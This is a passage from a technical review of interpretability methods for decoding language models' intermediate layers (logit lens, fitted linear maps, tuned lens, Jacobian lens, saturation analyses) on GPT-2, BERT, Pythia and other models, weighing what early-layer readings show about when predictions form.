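On GPT-2, the fitted map beat the logit lens at every layer in both Precision@k and surprisal. Its lead in Precision@1 exceeded 20 percentage points up to layer 44 of 48. Yom Din and colleagues give the following ranges for the map in what they call early layers. The last column gives the remainder.

| $k$ | Early top token among the final top $k$ | Early top token outside the final top $k$ |
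|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28–45% | 55–72% |
| 5 | 52–74% | 26–48% |
| 10 | 62–82% | 18–38% |

The first row shows that the early top token matches the final prediction at 28–45% of positions. That is frequent enough to justify "often" in the claim that early hidden states "often accurately approximate the final prediction", but at most positions the two tokens still differ. The claim also draws on the higher values of $k$. Precision@10 is much more lenient because it counts a hit even when the model's output ranks the early guess tenth and gives nearly all its probability to another token.

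In BERT, the logit lens scored close to zero in the first ten layers for all three values of $k$. The fitted map scored between 8% and 52% in those layers, depending on the layer and on $k$, and its Precision@1 exceeded 25% from layer 3 onwards. At most layers, its Precision@1 was more than 17 points higher than the lens's. Even with the map, however, BERT's early top token also differs from its final prediction more often than not.

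Yom Din and colleagues show how the readings differ on the sentence "aldridge had shoulder surgery in", followed by a masked word and a full stop. These are the five top tokens at three layers, without the marks for word fragments:

| Layer | Method | Top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | logit lens | fellowship, employment, agreement, ostal, com |
| 4 | fitted map | time, it, her, them, work |
| 12 | logit lens | cyclist, emergencies, seniors, cycling, pennsylvania |
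| 12 | fitted map | 2009, 2008, 2010, 2006, 2007 |
| 24 | both | september, november, december, august, july |

The map's guesses at layer 4 are common words that can follow "in". By layer 12 they are all years, so the state at the masked position evidently indicates a date. The model's final guesses are all months, so layer 12 is a miss under both Precision@1 and Precision@5, although its guesses are the right kind of answer. In another of the paper's examples, BERT fills a gap between "you will be asked to" and "continue reading". The final prediction is "please", which the map ranks second at layer 12, behind "be".

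They also checked the readings by hand. They took 50 news sentences, decoded BERT's state at the mask position for all 25 layers (counting the embeddings as layer 0), and judged how many of the top five tokens were grammatically plausible in each of the 1,250 cases. With the fitted map, 85.4% of the tokens were plausible, compared with 52.8% for the logit lens. The lens had more plausible tokens than the map in fewer than 4.3% of cases.

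This check supports the claim that the map's output is easier to interpret. It provides less evidence about when BERT reaches its answer, because grammatical plausibility is a weaker standard than agreement. For example, "in 2009" is grammatical after "surgery", and very common words fit into many sentences.

### Other model sizes, news text and newer models

The linear map outperformed direct projection in all four sizes of GPT-2, from 12 to 48 layers, and in both sizes of BERT. When Yom Din and colleagues plotted the scores against relative depth, the GPT-2 curves largely overlapped, but those for the two BERT models did not. Each GPT-2 model therefore reaches a given level of agreement at roughly the same fraction of its depth, so the larger models need more layers to reach it. If the early layers did a fixed amount of computation and the rest only refined the result, the larger models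 would be expected to reach that level at a smaller fraction of their depth.

To test whether the maps depend on the kind of text, the same group repeated the experiment with 24-layer models on English news sentences from 2020. Precision@1 differed from the Wikipedia results by an average of only 0.3% for GPT-2 and 1.4% for BERT. They then fitted the maps on one dataset and tested them on the other. BERT's score barely changed, with a relative drop of 0.1% in one direction and a relative rise of 1.1% in the other. GPT-2's score fell by 5.5% when they applied the news maps to Wikipedia and by 8% when they did the reverse. A relative loss of 8% would lower a Precision@1 of 40% to about 37%.

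Yom Din and colleagues conclude that the maps capture general features of the model's computation. The transfer test rules out maps that only work on encyclopaedia articles. However, news and Wikipedia are both edited English prose and share most of their common word sequences, so a map that had mainly captured those sequences would also transfer well. Yom Din and colleagues used only English data, but they expect the findings to hold in other languages.

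Seshadri (2024), in *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions*, applied the same setup of 9,000 training and 3,000 test sentences to the 48-layer GPT-2, Microsoft's Phi3-Mini and Meta's Llama2-7B. Through at least the first half of each model, predictions made with the full matrix again matched the final prediction more often than those made by direct projection. The benefit is therefore not limited to GPT-2 and BERT.

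### Combining maps with real layers

A direct map to the last layer skips every layer in between. Yom Din and colleagues also tested whether skipping several short stretches works better. In the 24-layer GPT-2, they alternated between running real layers and applying fitted maps. One scheme runs layer 1, replaces layer 2 with a map, runs layer 3, and so on, so it runs 12 real layers spread over the whole network. The direct method would instead run the first 12 layers and then map to the last.

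Some of these schemes agreed with the full model more often than the direct map did. To choose among them, the researchers multiplied the $r^2$ scores of the maps in each scheme and picked the scheme with the highest product. This worked well when fewer than half of the layers ran, but other schemes did better when more layers ran. The results suggest that a linear map from an early layer cannot replace what some later layers compute, since spreading out the real layers would bring no benefit if the early states already held the whole answer in linear form.

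Another experiment replaced only one type of component. After a chosen layer of the same GPT-2, they substituted a fitted matrix $B_j$ for the attention block in each remaining layer $j$ and kept everything else:

$$a=x+B_j\,\mathrm{LN}(x),\qquad x'=a+\mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}(a)).$$

The matrix treats every position separately, so no information can move between positions after the chosen layer. In separate runs, similar matrices replaced the feed-forward blocks or the layer normalisations inside the blocks.

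From about layer 7, all three replacements agreed with the full model more often than the direct map did, and replacing attention did the least damage. Yom Din and colleagues suggest that a position often gathers the context it needs in the early layers, and they speculate that late attention adds important information only "in more delicate cases". Alternatively, they suggest, replacing attention may have done the least damage because replacing the feed-forward blocks or normalisations distorts the inputs of later attention blocks, and these errors may build up over several layers. They have no explanation for why the scores for replacing normalisation rose sharply between layers 5 and 8.

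Replacing attention is the most informative experiment about the role of context, because it changes the later computation instead of only reading an early state. But it does not show that the prediction is finished at the chosen layer, because the remaining feed-forward blocks still run. Those blocks must contribute something that the direct map lacks, or the two methods would do equally well. The fitted matrices also supply the average effect of attention for a given input, so the experiment removes what attention retrieves from a particular sentence but keeps what it usually adds.

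### What a regression can learn about later layers

The direct map has the same problem. It may recover information that an early state holds in an unfamiliar format, as in the rotation example, but it may also learn what the later layers usually add. Early agreement with the final prediction could result from either.

Take the toy model without any rotation, and suppose that the early state is (2, 1) in every text. In 80% of the texts a later layer adds (−1.5, 2), which makes the final state (0.5, 3) and the prediction "cat". In the remaining 20% it adds nothing, so the final state is (2, 1) and the prediction is "the". The early state is identical in both groups and cannot indicate which outcome will follow. The regression minimises its error by sending that state to the average of the final states:

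$$0.8\,(0.5,\,3)+0.2\,(2,\,1)=(0.8,\,2.6).$$

The top token of this average is "cat", so the fitted map reaches a Precision@1 of 80%, against 20% for the logit lens. In every text, though, a later layer determines whether the model predicts "cat" or "the".

In a real model, the early states differ between texts, and a fitted map can use both these differences and the averages. Seshadri's results suggest that the averages may matter a good deal. Besides the full matrix, he tested a narrow map that normalises the hidden state, compresses it to 1% of its width and expands it again. In the 48-layer GPT-2, the compression reduces 1,600 numbers to 16. The narrow map matched the model's final prediction less often than the full matrix did, but it still beat the logit lens up to at least half the depth of all three models.

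Seshadri found this surprising, because one would expect such compression to destroy most of the information in the state. One possible explanation is that a map needs little information about the particular text to beat the logit lens in early layers. It might be enough to distinguish a few broad situations and return a typical final state for each. Seshadri did not test this explanation. The full matrix still does better, which shows that the additional detail is useful.

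Researchers can also build a linear map without fitting it to final states. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models, decodes states with a matrix of average derivatives:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Each derivative describes how a small change to the state at position $t$ and layer $\ell$ would change the final state at the same or a later position $t'$. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. Apart from using this average matrix, decoding works as it does with a fitted map.

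The two approaches can give different results. Suppose that a late attention block copies a value from an earlier word into the final state, and that one entry of the early state matches that value in every training text because the two words always occur together. Regression gives that entry a coefficient of 1, but its derivative is 0 because changing it would not affect the final state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* warns that linear probes in general may recover information that the model encodes but does not use.

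With average derivatives, the readings in roughly the first third of the network were noisy and mostly impossible to interpret. The study does not establish whether the early layers lack suitable content or the method fails to read it. These results are only loosely comparable to those of Yom Din and colleagues, because the models are very different and the derivative method also covers effects on later tokens. They do show that a matrix that doesn't come from a regression on final states won't necessarily give meaningful early readings.

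### The baseline at layer 0

Some of the early agreement could come from general word statistics. Layer 0 is a natural baseline for measuring how much, because no attention block has run yet. The following argument is an inference from the two architectures. Yom Din and colleagues did not make it, and they compare the fitted map only with the logit lens. But their maps start at layer 0, so their experiment includes the relevant measurement.

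At layer 0, GPT-2's state holds only the current token and its position, so a map can at best estimate the average final state for that combination. Any agreement at layer 0 therefore reflects which tokens tend to follow which, rather than a prediction GPT-2 has formed from the text.

The logit lens is a poor baseline at layer 0. It returns the current token there, and since few tokens occur twice in a row, it is almost always wrong. The fitted map can easily score higher without using any context. The evidence that GPT-2 forms a prediction early is therefore how much the map's score rises above its score at layer 0.

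Testing on single sentences may strengthen the effect. At the first token of a sentence, even the full GPT-2 has no earlier words to use, so layer 0 already holds all the input for the final prediction. A high score there is not evidence of how quickly the model processes context. Longer texts would contain a smaller share of such positions.

BERT has an even lower baseline because its masked position starts without a current token. From that starting point, the fitted map can only produce roughly the same guess for every sentence, perhaps varying somewhat by position, so any agreement with the final prediction is a coincidence.

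The lowest score reported for BERT's first ten layers is 8%. This must be a Precision@1, because Precision@k cannot fall as $k$ increases, and it must come from before layer 3, because Precision@1 exceeds 25% from that layer onwards. BERT's Precision@1 therefore rises by at least 17 points by layer 3. Changes in how the state encodes its position might account for a little of this gain, but most of it should come from context that attention has brought in. The 8% may somewhat understate what a constant guess could achieve, because the regression aims at the average final state, and the top token of an average state need not be the most common prediction.

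The two example sentences, though hand-picked, also show that the readings at layer 4 depend on more than general word frequency. The map gives "time", "it", "her", "them" and "work" after "surgery in", and "be", "get", "go", "help" and "have" after "asked to". Both states started from the same mask embedding, so the difference in grammar must come from the surrounding words.

BERT's lower scores are therefore better evidence of early predictions than GPT-2's higher ones. GPT-2's state contains a useful clue from the start, so a score of 28% or even 45% means little until one subtracts the clue's contribution. In BERT, almost all of the score above the initial level depends on the sentence.

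### Comparisons with word statistics

A bigram model predicts the next token from the current one alone. Few studies compare fitted readings with a baseline of this kind, and those that do seldom use the same task as Yom Din and colleagues. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to read later tokens from a single hidden state of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. A bigram model built from 900,000 documents predicted the token after next correctly 20.1% of the time. Their best method, a trained prompt, more than doubled this figure in the middle layers, so the states there hold much more than bigram statistics. However, that method also runs the model's later layers, and they tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. The 20.1% cannot simply be subtracted from GPT-2's early scores, but it shows that word statistics alone can produce a sizeable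 share of correct guesses.

Lenient scores need a baseline even more. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a small neural network trained to read the colour of an object from hidden states placed the right answer among its top ten tokens in 82–88% of cases across six models. A control probe did at least as well in every model, scoring 88–99%. By the study's estimate, a probe that ignored its input could reach about 88% by learning how often each answer occurs. The task has few possible answers, so it is an extreme case. But Precision@10 has a similar weakness, since a frequent token such as "the" will often be among the ten most probable tokens whether or not the early layer has processed the context. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the most frequent tokens dominate early-layer predictions.

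Other measurements suggest that much of the computation happens in later layers. *Patchscopes* (2024) compared the logit lens with an affine map and with a method that inserts a hidden state into a separate run of the model. All three did worse in the first ten layers, where the affine map was only slightly ahead. The paper describes this result as expected because the model is still mixing context into each position there, but it also concludes that early states usually carry information about the prediction. It calls its affine map a tuned lens, but according to *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024), which used the same code, the code fits the map by least squares on 8,000 text sequences, so the result is directly relevant to Yom Din and colleagues' method.

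Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, measured how often each layer of the 12-layer GPT-2 gives the correct next token. Under both the logit lens and the tuned lens, accuracy rose by about 1–2 percentage points per layer at first, and by 5–6 points in each of the eighth to tenth layers. Gains of this size mean that the later layers replace many wrong guesses with right ones, although accuracy is not the same as agreement with the final prediction.

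Chang and Bergen ran the most direct test of whether a linear map can produce predictions from a state that contains no context. They applied a map to the input embeddings of a retrained 12-layer GPT-2 and compared the resulting predictions with real bigram statistics. They measured the correlation between the two sets of surprisals, where surprisal is the negative log probability of the token that actually came next. Decoding the embeddings without a map gave a correlation of 0.680, and the map raised it to 0.921. For Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, the map raised the correlation from 0.628 to 0.936. For the smaller Pythia 160M, the correlation with the map was only 0.615.

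They fitted this map to targets from a small part of the network, selected to reproduce bigram predictions, rather than to GPT-2's ordinary final states. The experiment shows that a matrix can turn embeddings into good bigram predictions, but it does not measure how far Yom Din and colleagues' matrices do so. Bigram statistics also fall far short of fully explaining GPT-2's output. The correlation between bigram surprisals and those of the complete model was about 0.58 for the 24-layer and 36-layer versions.

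Chang and Bergen conclude that a fitted lens may be too strong a probe, since it can extract a prediction from a state where the model has not yet made one. They consider the plain logit lens too weak in early layers, where it misses predictions that may be present. They think it remains unclear what should count as an intermediate prediction.

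## Where direct projection fails and how trained lenses correct it

GPT-2 is an easy case for the logit lens. In 2021, the blogger behind *interpreting GPT* tried the method on GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, and got almost nothing useful from the intermediate layers. Belrose and colleagues found similar failures in two more model families, so they developed the tuned lens, which uses a trained correction for each layer.

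The blogger's own remedy for GPT-Neo was to keep the model's last layer in the reading:

$$\mathrm{LN}_f\big(h_\ell+u_L(h_\ell)\big)\,W_U .$$

Here $u_L(h_\ell)$ is the update that the last layer computes when it receives the early state directly. This version of the lens helped only partly. When Belrose and colleagues applied it to GPT-Neo-2.7B on an excerpt from the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer, they got no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

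The logit lens fails differently on BLOOM, an open multilingual model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half of their layers, the top token is often the input token rather than a plausible next word. In the smallest BLOOM model tested, with 560 million parameters, the lens gave the input token a very high probability at many layers and positions. This makes it hard to tell when the model forms its prediction. The hidden state may already contain a good guess at the next token, but if it also contains a strong trace of the current one, the output vectors would still rank the current token first.

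### A bias of four to five bits

A lens that favours the same tokens in every text is harder to spot from single examples than one that produces nonsense tokens. Belrose and colleagues detect this bias by measuring the KL divergence between the average probabilities of the final output and those of the lens. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, it is about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even when the lens keeps the last layer. This means that the final output gives a token, on average, about 16 to 32 times the probability that the lens gives it (using a geometric mean weighted by each token's final probability). On the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, so two models of very different size agree far more closely on how often each token should come up than the lens and the model it reads do.

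The lens's readings are often described as a belief that the model revises from layer to layer. But a rational forecaster cannot expect to revise a forecast in a known direction. Someone who knows on Monday that their estimate will rise, on average, from 1% to 16% by Friday should raise it immediately. Belrose and colleagues illustrate this with a bet. Suppose the lens gives a token a probability of 1% on average and the final output gives it 16%. At the lens's odds, a ticket that pays a dollar if that token comes next costs one cent on average. If the final output is right on average, the ticket is worth 16 cents, so a gambler could profit by buying one at every position without looking at the text.

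The argument applies to the lens's readings, not necessarily to the model. GPT-Neo's middle layers may not contain mistaken predictions, because the later layers may make the same adjustment on every input, which the lens leaves out. Removing the bias also wouldn't be enough to make a reading informative, since a lens that always returned the model's average output would be unbiased.

### Where the errors come from

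The logit lens replaces all later updates with zero. This choice is arbitrary if those updates have a nonzero average, because the model may depend on that average as a constant term in the output layer's input.

The three-token toy model shows the effect. Its vectors are "the" = (1, 0), "cat" = (0, 1) and "sat" = (−1, 0). Suppose the later layers add (−2, 0) in every text.

| | Early state | Logit lens | Final state | Final prediction |
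|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | (2, 1) | the | (0, 1) | cat |
| Text B | (3, 0.5) | the | (1, 0.5) | the |

The lens returns "the" for both texts, so it is biased towards that word. But the early states already differ in the way that determines the final predictions, and adding (−2, 0) to each state makes the lens return the correct final prediction for both texts.

Another source of error is rogue dimensions, a small number of coordinates whose values vary far more than the rest. They are spread unevenly over the layers. In Pythia 12B, two appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics of the hidden states from there on. Layer normalisation lets a large value in one coordinate shrink all the others. For example, if a state has 768 entries, one equal to 100 and the rest split about equally between 1 and −1, the large entry raises the standard deviation from about 1 to about 3.7, so normalisation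 shrinks every other entry to roughly a quarter of its size. The large entry also contributes to the logit of every token whose output vector is not zero in that coordinate. If it is present at an early layer and absent at the end, or the reverse, the lens will misjudge many tokens at once.

The remaining cause is representational drift. For each layer of Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues computed the covariance matrix $C$ of the hidden states, which records how the coordinates vary together across texts. They compared two layers with a cosine similarity that ignores overall scale:

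$$\frac{\langle C_\ell, C_m\rangle}{\lVert C_\ell\rVert\,\lVert C_m\rVert}.$$

With the two rogue dimensions removed, the similarity between layers' covariances fell smoothly as the layers got farther apart. The final layer's covariance often differed sharply even from those of the layers just before it, which is a problem for the logit lens because it decodes every layer as if it were the last.

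Covariance changes between layers when the encoding drifts, but also when a layer adds new information, so a transfer test gives better evidence of drift. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on one layer, used it on another, and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. Predictions worsened only slightly between neighbouring layers and more where the covariances were less similar, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between similarity and the drop in performance. Lenses trained on layers with the rogue dimensions also did worse on layers without them than the other way round. The encoding in Pythia therefore seems to shift gradually, and a correction fitted at one layer remains roughly valid for the next few.

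### Building the tuned lens

The tuned lens adds one correction for each kind of error. A learned vector $b_\ell$ takes the place of the missing average update:

$$\mathrm{LN}_f(h_\ell+b_\ell)\,W_U .$$

This would be enough for the toy table above. It cannot undo a rotation or rescale single coordinates, so Belrose and colleagues also put in a learned matrix $A_\ell$, which converts the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those that the output layer expects:

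$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)=\mathrm{LN}_f(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)\,W_U .$$

Belrose and colleagues call the pair $(A_\ell, b_\ell)$ a translator. The output matrix $W_U$ stays fixed, which keeps the translator fairly small. For the 48-layer GPT-2, $A_\ell$ has 2.56 million entries (1,600 × 1,600), while each layer's new output matrix would have about 80 million. They found that training new output matrices also took many more steps and often gave worse predictions.

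The language model itself does not change during training. For each layer, the procedure looks for the translator that minimises the average divergence between the model's final distribution $p$ and the lens's distribution $q_\ell$:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell)\big].$$

The lens is trained to match the model's final output distribution rather than the correct next word, so training doesn't reward it for learning facts about language that the model never learned. However, the final distribution includes everything the later layers contributed, so training does reward the lens for predicting what those layers will do.

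Training the translators starts from $A_\ell = I$ and $b_\ell = 0$, which is exactly the logit lens. It takes 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 65 million tokens, far more than the 9,000 hidden states used to fit each linear map. A full set of translators still trains in under an hour on one machine with eight GPUs. Translators also transfer well to a related model. When translators trained on Meta's LLaMA 13B were applied to Vicuna 13B, a chat model built from it, the divergence from the final output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher on web text than with translators trained on Vicuna itself. On a set of conversations, there was no significant difference.

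On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens removes most of the bias and gives sensible tokens for the excerpt where the logit lens had failed up to layer 21. On BLOOM-560M, it improves the predictions with or without the last layer included in the decoding, so it does more than the blogger's earlier remedy.

The results for GPT-2 are in an appendix, as plots of perplexity at each layer. Perplexity measures how well a distribution predicts the actual next token:

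$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q_\ell(x_i)\Big),$$

where $x_i$ is the true token at position $i$, and lower values are better. Belrose and colleagues report much lower perplexity for the tuned lens than for the logit lens across all the model families they tested, GPT-2 included. The training text for GPT-2's lens was the validation part of the Pile, a large open text collection, because OpenAI has not published a validation set for the model.

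These plots support the claim that the logit lens understates what a trained decoder can get out of GPT-2's early layers. They do not show how often the early top token matches the final prediction (Precision@1). A lens can also greatly improve its perplexity without using the context, by replacing confident but wrong predictions with the model's average token frequencies.

No comparable result exists for BERT. Belrose and colleagues tested only next-token models and left out OPT-350M because it uses post-norm, which BERT also uses. The case for early predictions in BERT therefore still depends on the fitted linear map.

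### Matching states or matching probabilities

The fitted linear map and the tuned lens have nearly the same form, but they minimise different errors. The linear map is fitted by regression, which gives equal weight to errors of equal size in the final hidden state, whether or not they change any token's rank. The tuned lens is trained to match the output probabilities, so its estimate of the final hidden state can be wrong as long as those probabilities are right. Belrose and colleagues mention the concurrent paper by Yom Din and colleagues but leave a comparison for future work.

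Both objectives lead to an average in the earlier toy example, where every text has the same early state but 80% end in "cat" and the rest in "the". Regression returned the average final state, (0.8, 2.6), which decodes to about 83% for "cat" and 14% for "the". The tuned lens would return the average of the two final distributions, 77% for "cat" and 20% for "the", because that is the single distribution with the lowest expected divergence. The lens can match it exactly by moving the state to about (1.06, 2.40).

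The tuned lens is better calibrated here, and its bias is exactly zero. But it predicts "cat" for every text, as regression does, so better calibration does not fix the error of attributing to an early layer a prediction that a later layer determines.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compared the tuned lens with the logit lens on Claude models. In the first third of the layers, the two lenses gave very different tokens, even though the tuned lens's matrix $A_\ell$ hardly changed the direction of the vectors used to score each token. Removing the tuned lens's constant vector $b_\ell$, which is the same for every text, reduced the divergence between the two readings to nearly zero, so almost all of the tuned lens's advantage at these depths came from that vector.

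The studies discussed here don't include the same test for GPT-2, though it would be simple to run. GPT-2 is much smaller and the logit lens works better on its early layers, so the constant might account for less of the gain. Until someone runs the test, a lower perplexity at GPT-2's first layers is weak evidence that those layers compute a prediction from the context.

A trained lens can also make readings look more meaningful than they are. In another appendix, Belrose and colleagues decoded vectors from the weight matrices of a small Pythia model and scored each list of top tokens by how similar the tokens were to one another. They repeated this with shuffled weights, which contain no meaningful structure. For seven of the eight kinds of vector, the shuffled weights scored higher under the tuned lens than the real weights did under the logit lens. Real weights usually still beat shuffled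 ones within each method, so the tuned lens did detect some structure. But a list of related words is not enough to show that a vector encodes them, and the more grammatical tokens that the fitted map produced for BERT would be more convincing with a similar control.

### How much training helps in a small model

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) reports the gain as accuracy instead of perplexity. Its model has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers, like the smallest GPT-2, but limits many internal values to the range from 0 to 1 to make them easier to interpret. In the middle layers, direct projection reached a decoding accuracy of about 0.05 to 0.08, and a learned linear lens raised this to between 0.30 and 0.36. Direct projection therefore missed most of what the learned lens could decode, though about two thirds of the learned lens's readings were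 still wrong. These figures come from a single training run of an unusual design and may not carry over to GPT-2, where direct projection works better.

Oskin also decodes what each block adds to the residual stream for the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", which the model completes with "worst". With the plain lens, words such as "best" and "worst" don't appear until layer 9, counting from 0. With the tuned lens, "worst" is among the top five tokens of a feed-forward update at layer 3, and "opposite" ranks first at layer 5.

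The tuned lens may show "worst" at layer 3 because it is trained to predict the model's final output. That explanation fits "opposite" less well, because the model does not go on to output it. However, Oskin reads the plain lens only at the final position and the tuned lens at whichever position looked most relevant for each update, which may account for some of the six-layer head start. Even in this example, "worst" does not rank first until the last few layers.

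### A lens that does not aim at the output

The Claude study introduces an alternative, the Jacobian lens, which multiplies a state by the matrix of average derivatives $J_\ell$ before decoding it. The logit lens is the special case $J_\ell=I$, in which a small change at layer $\ell$ would reach the end of the network unaltered. This is nearly true for the last layers, where the two lenses give similar readings, but less so for earlier layers. Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens has no constant term, and unlike the tuned lens, it is not trained to match the model's output.

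*J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's community pages, gives a small example with Google's Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens first returns ordinary continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". It shows "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "Spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to 24, after which words like "legs" and "claws" rank higher.

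"Spiders" is not a sensible next word after "has", and every measure of agreement with the final prediction would count it as an error, even though it names the step a person would take to reach "eight legs". At a similar depth, the logit lens gives grammatical continuations unrelated to spiders. A miss under Precision@1 can therefore mean that the layer holds either nothing relevant or an intermediate result.

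The tuned lens tends to hide intermediate results. For one prompt that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers with "red", the Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" but returns fragments such as "vah" in the first 58% of the network. The tuned lens already shows "red" 38% of the way through and continues to show it to the end, with "Mars" only at lower ranks. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains the early "red" as a guess based on signals that indicate what kind of answer is coming, with the lens returning the most likely token of that kind.

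A measure of early agreement would count "red" as a success for the tuned lens from 38% depth onwards, but it is unclear whether it should. The state at that depth may already determine the answer, or it may only indicate that a colour comes next, with "red" as the usual choice. Testing many prompts whose answers are different colours would distinguish these explanations better than one example can.

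The study also made a larger comparison using six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires the model to work out a known word that is neither in the text nor the next token. The Jacobian lens found these words most reliably, and the tuned lens did worst. The test was bound to penalise the tuned lens, which is trained to return the next token, especially on the two sets where that token was only a full stop or a line break. But the tuned lens matched the model's own next-token distribution most closely at every depth, and the Jacobian lens matched it less closely than even the logit lens through most of the network.

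The tuned lens is better than the logit lens for measuring how well one can predict the output from a given layer, but its accuracy is a drawback when the question is what the layer itself contributes. Interventions, such as those Belrose and colleagues made on Pythia, test that contribution more directly than any lens reading.

### Readings that depend on the training text

A lens trained on text may pick up properties of that text. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sparse Readout Prism* by fitting lenses on different languages and applying them to the same hidden states. They used 80 prompts and four layers each of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and Mistral's Ministral-3-8B. Besides Jacobian lenses, they fitted maps by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients and is therefore closely related to Yom Din and colleagues' method.

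| Model | Lenses compared | Prompts with different top tokens, by layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral | Jacobian, English and Chinese | 64–100% |
| Ministral | Jacobian, two sets of English texts | 1–8% |
| Ministral | Jacobian, two sets of Chinese texts | 2–10% |
| Qwen | Jacobian, English and Chinese | 51–80% |
| Qwen | Ridge, English and Chinese | 24–94% |
| Qwen | Jacobian and ridge, both English | 49–92% |

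When Qwen was given a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, the English lens decoded its layer 26 state as "London", and the Chinese lens decoded the same state as the Chinese word for London. These results weaken the inference, made by some researchers, that English tokens at intermediate layers are evidence that a model computes in English.

The danger is probably smaller for GPT-2, because all the lenses discussed for it were fitted on mainly English text, and on Ministral, lenses fitted on different texts in one language nearly always agreed. The last row of the table is more worrying, because it compares two methods on the same text. At every layer tested, they gave different top tokens on roughly half of the prompts or more. A statement that a model "predicts" some token at a given layer is therefore incomplete without the name of the lens.

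He and colleagues then asked what such a token score consists of. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each token's output vector from a limited number of shared directions. For a state $\tilde h$ that a lens has already transformed and normalised, the logit of token $v$ becomes

$$\tilde h\cdot w_v=\tilde h\cdot\mu+\sum_i z_{v,i}\,(\tilde h\cdot d_i)+\tilde h\cdot r_v .$$

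Each token's output vector $w_v$ is the sum of the average output vector $\mu$, shared directions $d_i$ weighted by $z_{v,i}$, and a remainder $r_v$. After the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens on a smaller Qwen model scores "bug" 20.37 points above "insect". The shared directions contribute 20.43 points to this difference and the remainder contributes −0.06. The largest contributions come from directions associated with software defects. A reader could not tell from the token alone which sense of "bug" the score reflects.

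The method can also show when two different tokens get their scores from similar directions, as "London" and its Chinese equivalent mostly do. When the English and Chinese Jacobian lenses disagreed, their top tokens shared a leading direction 44% of the time on Qwen and about 60% on Ministral. Many disagreements are therefore differences of wording, but more than half of those on Qwen are harder to explain. The reconstruction is also approximate, with a median error of about 10% on differences between two logits, and a new training run can divide the same score among different directions. The method analyses the score after the lens has been applied, so any prediction the lens has added about the later layers is already part of $\tilde h$.

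## How early predictions change with depth

A lens reading shows one token at one position. To find out how often early predictions last, researchers take readings at thousands of positions and record the layer from which the top token stays the same. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) did this for the 24-layer GPT-2 in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. In 58% of their examples, the final prediction became the top token for good only in one of the last three layers.

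### Saturation counts

They decoded every layer with the model's own output matrix, as the logit lens does, and used 10,000 examples from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For comparison, they repeated the count on WikiLM, a 16-layer next-token model trained on the same collection. The table shows sums of their percentages for single layers.

| Share of the layers completed | Saturated in GPT-2 | Saturated in WikiLM |
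|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 6.5% | 28.8% |
| One half | 12.4% | 35.4% |
| Three quarters | 27.2% | 54.3% |
| All but the last layer | about 66% | 84.8% |

In GPT-2, 34.15% of the examples need every layer. WikiLM's predictions settle much earlier, and its third layer alone fixes 13.7% of them. Geva and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may saturate later because it spreads its computation over more layers. This cannot fully explain the gap, which remains when we compare the models at the same fraction of their depth. WikiLM also differs from GPT-2 in that it has a vocabulary of 267,744 whole words, does not normalise after its feed-forward updates, and was trained on the same kind of text as the test examples. The logit lens may also decode WikiLM's early layers better than GPT-2's.

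Some of the early saturation probably comes from easy cases. In both models, a small group of feed-forward vectors strongly promotes common tokens such as stopwords. These vectors are active mostly when the input is three tokens or fewer, or when the next token is obvious, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence.

The 12.4% for the first half of GPT-2 is lower than the 28–45% early agreement that Yom Din and colleagues found with a fitted map on the 48-layer version, but saturation is a stricter measure than early agreement, and the logit lens decodes early layers less well than a fitted map. The formula in the 2022 study also leaves out GPT-2's final normalisation, which can change how the tokens rank. When the researchers decoded feed-forward vectors with and without normalisation, the two lists of top 30 tokens overlapped by 64.5% on average.

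### How a new token takes first place

An earlier study of the same 16-layer model offers a way to see what moves a token up or down. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, describe a feed-forward block as a store of several thousand patterns. Each pattern has a key vector, which the block compares with its input, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to the strength of the match, $m_i$:

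$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_i m_i v_i .$$

A logit is a dot product, so if we ignore normalisation, each term changes the logit of a token with output vector $e_w$ by $m_i\,(v_i\cdot e_w)$. We can therefore attribute a token's gain in a layer to particular value vectors.

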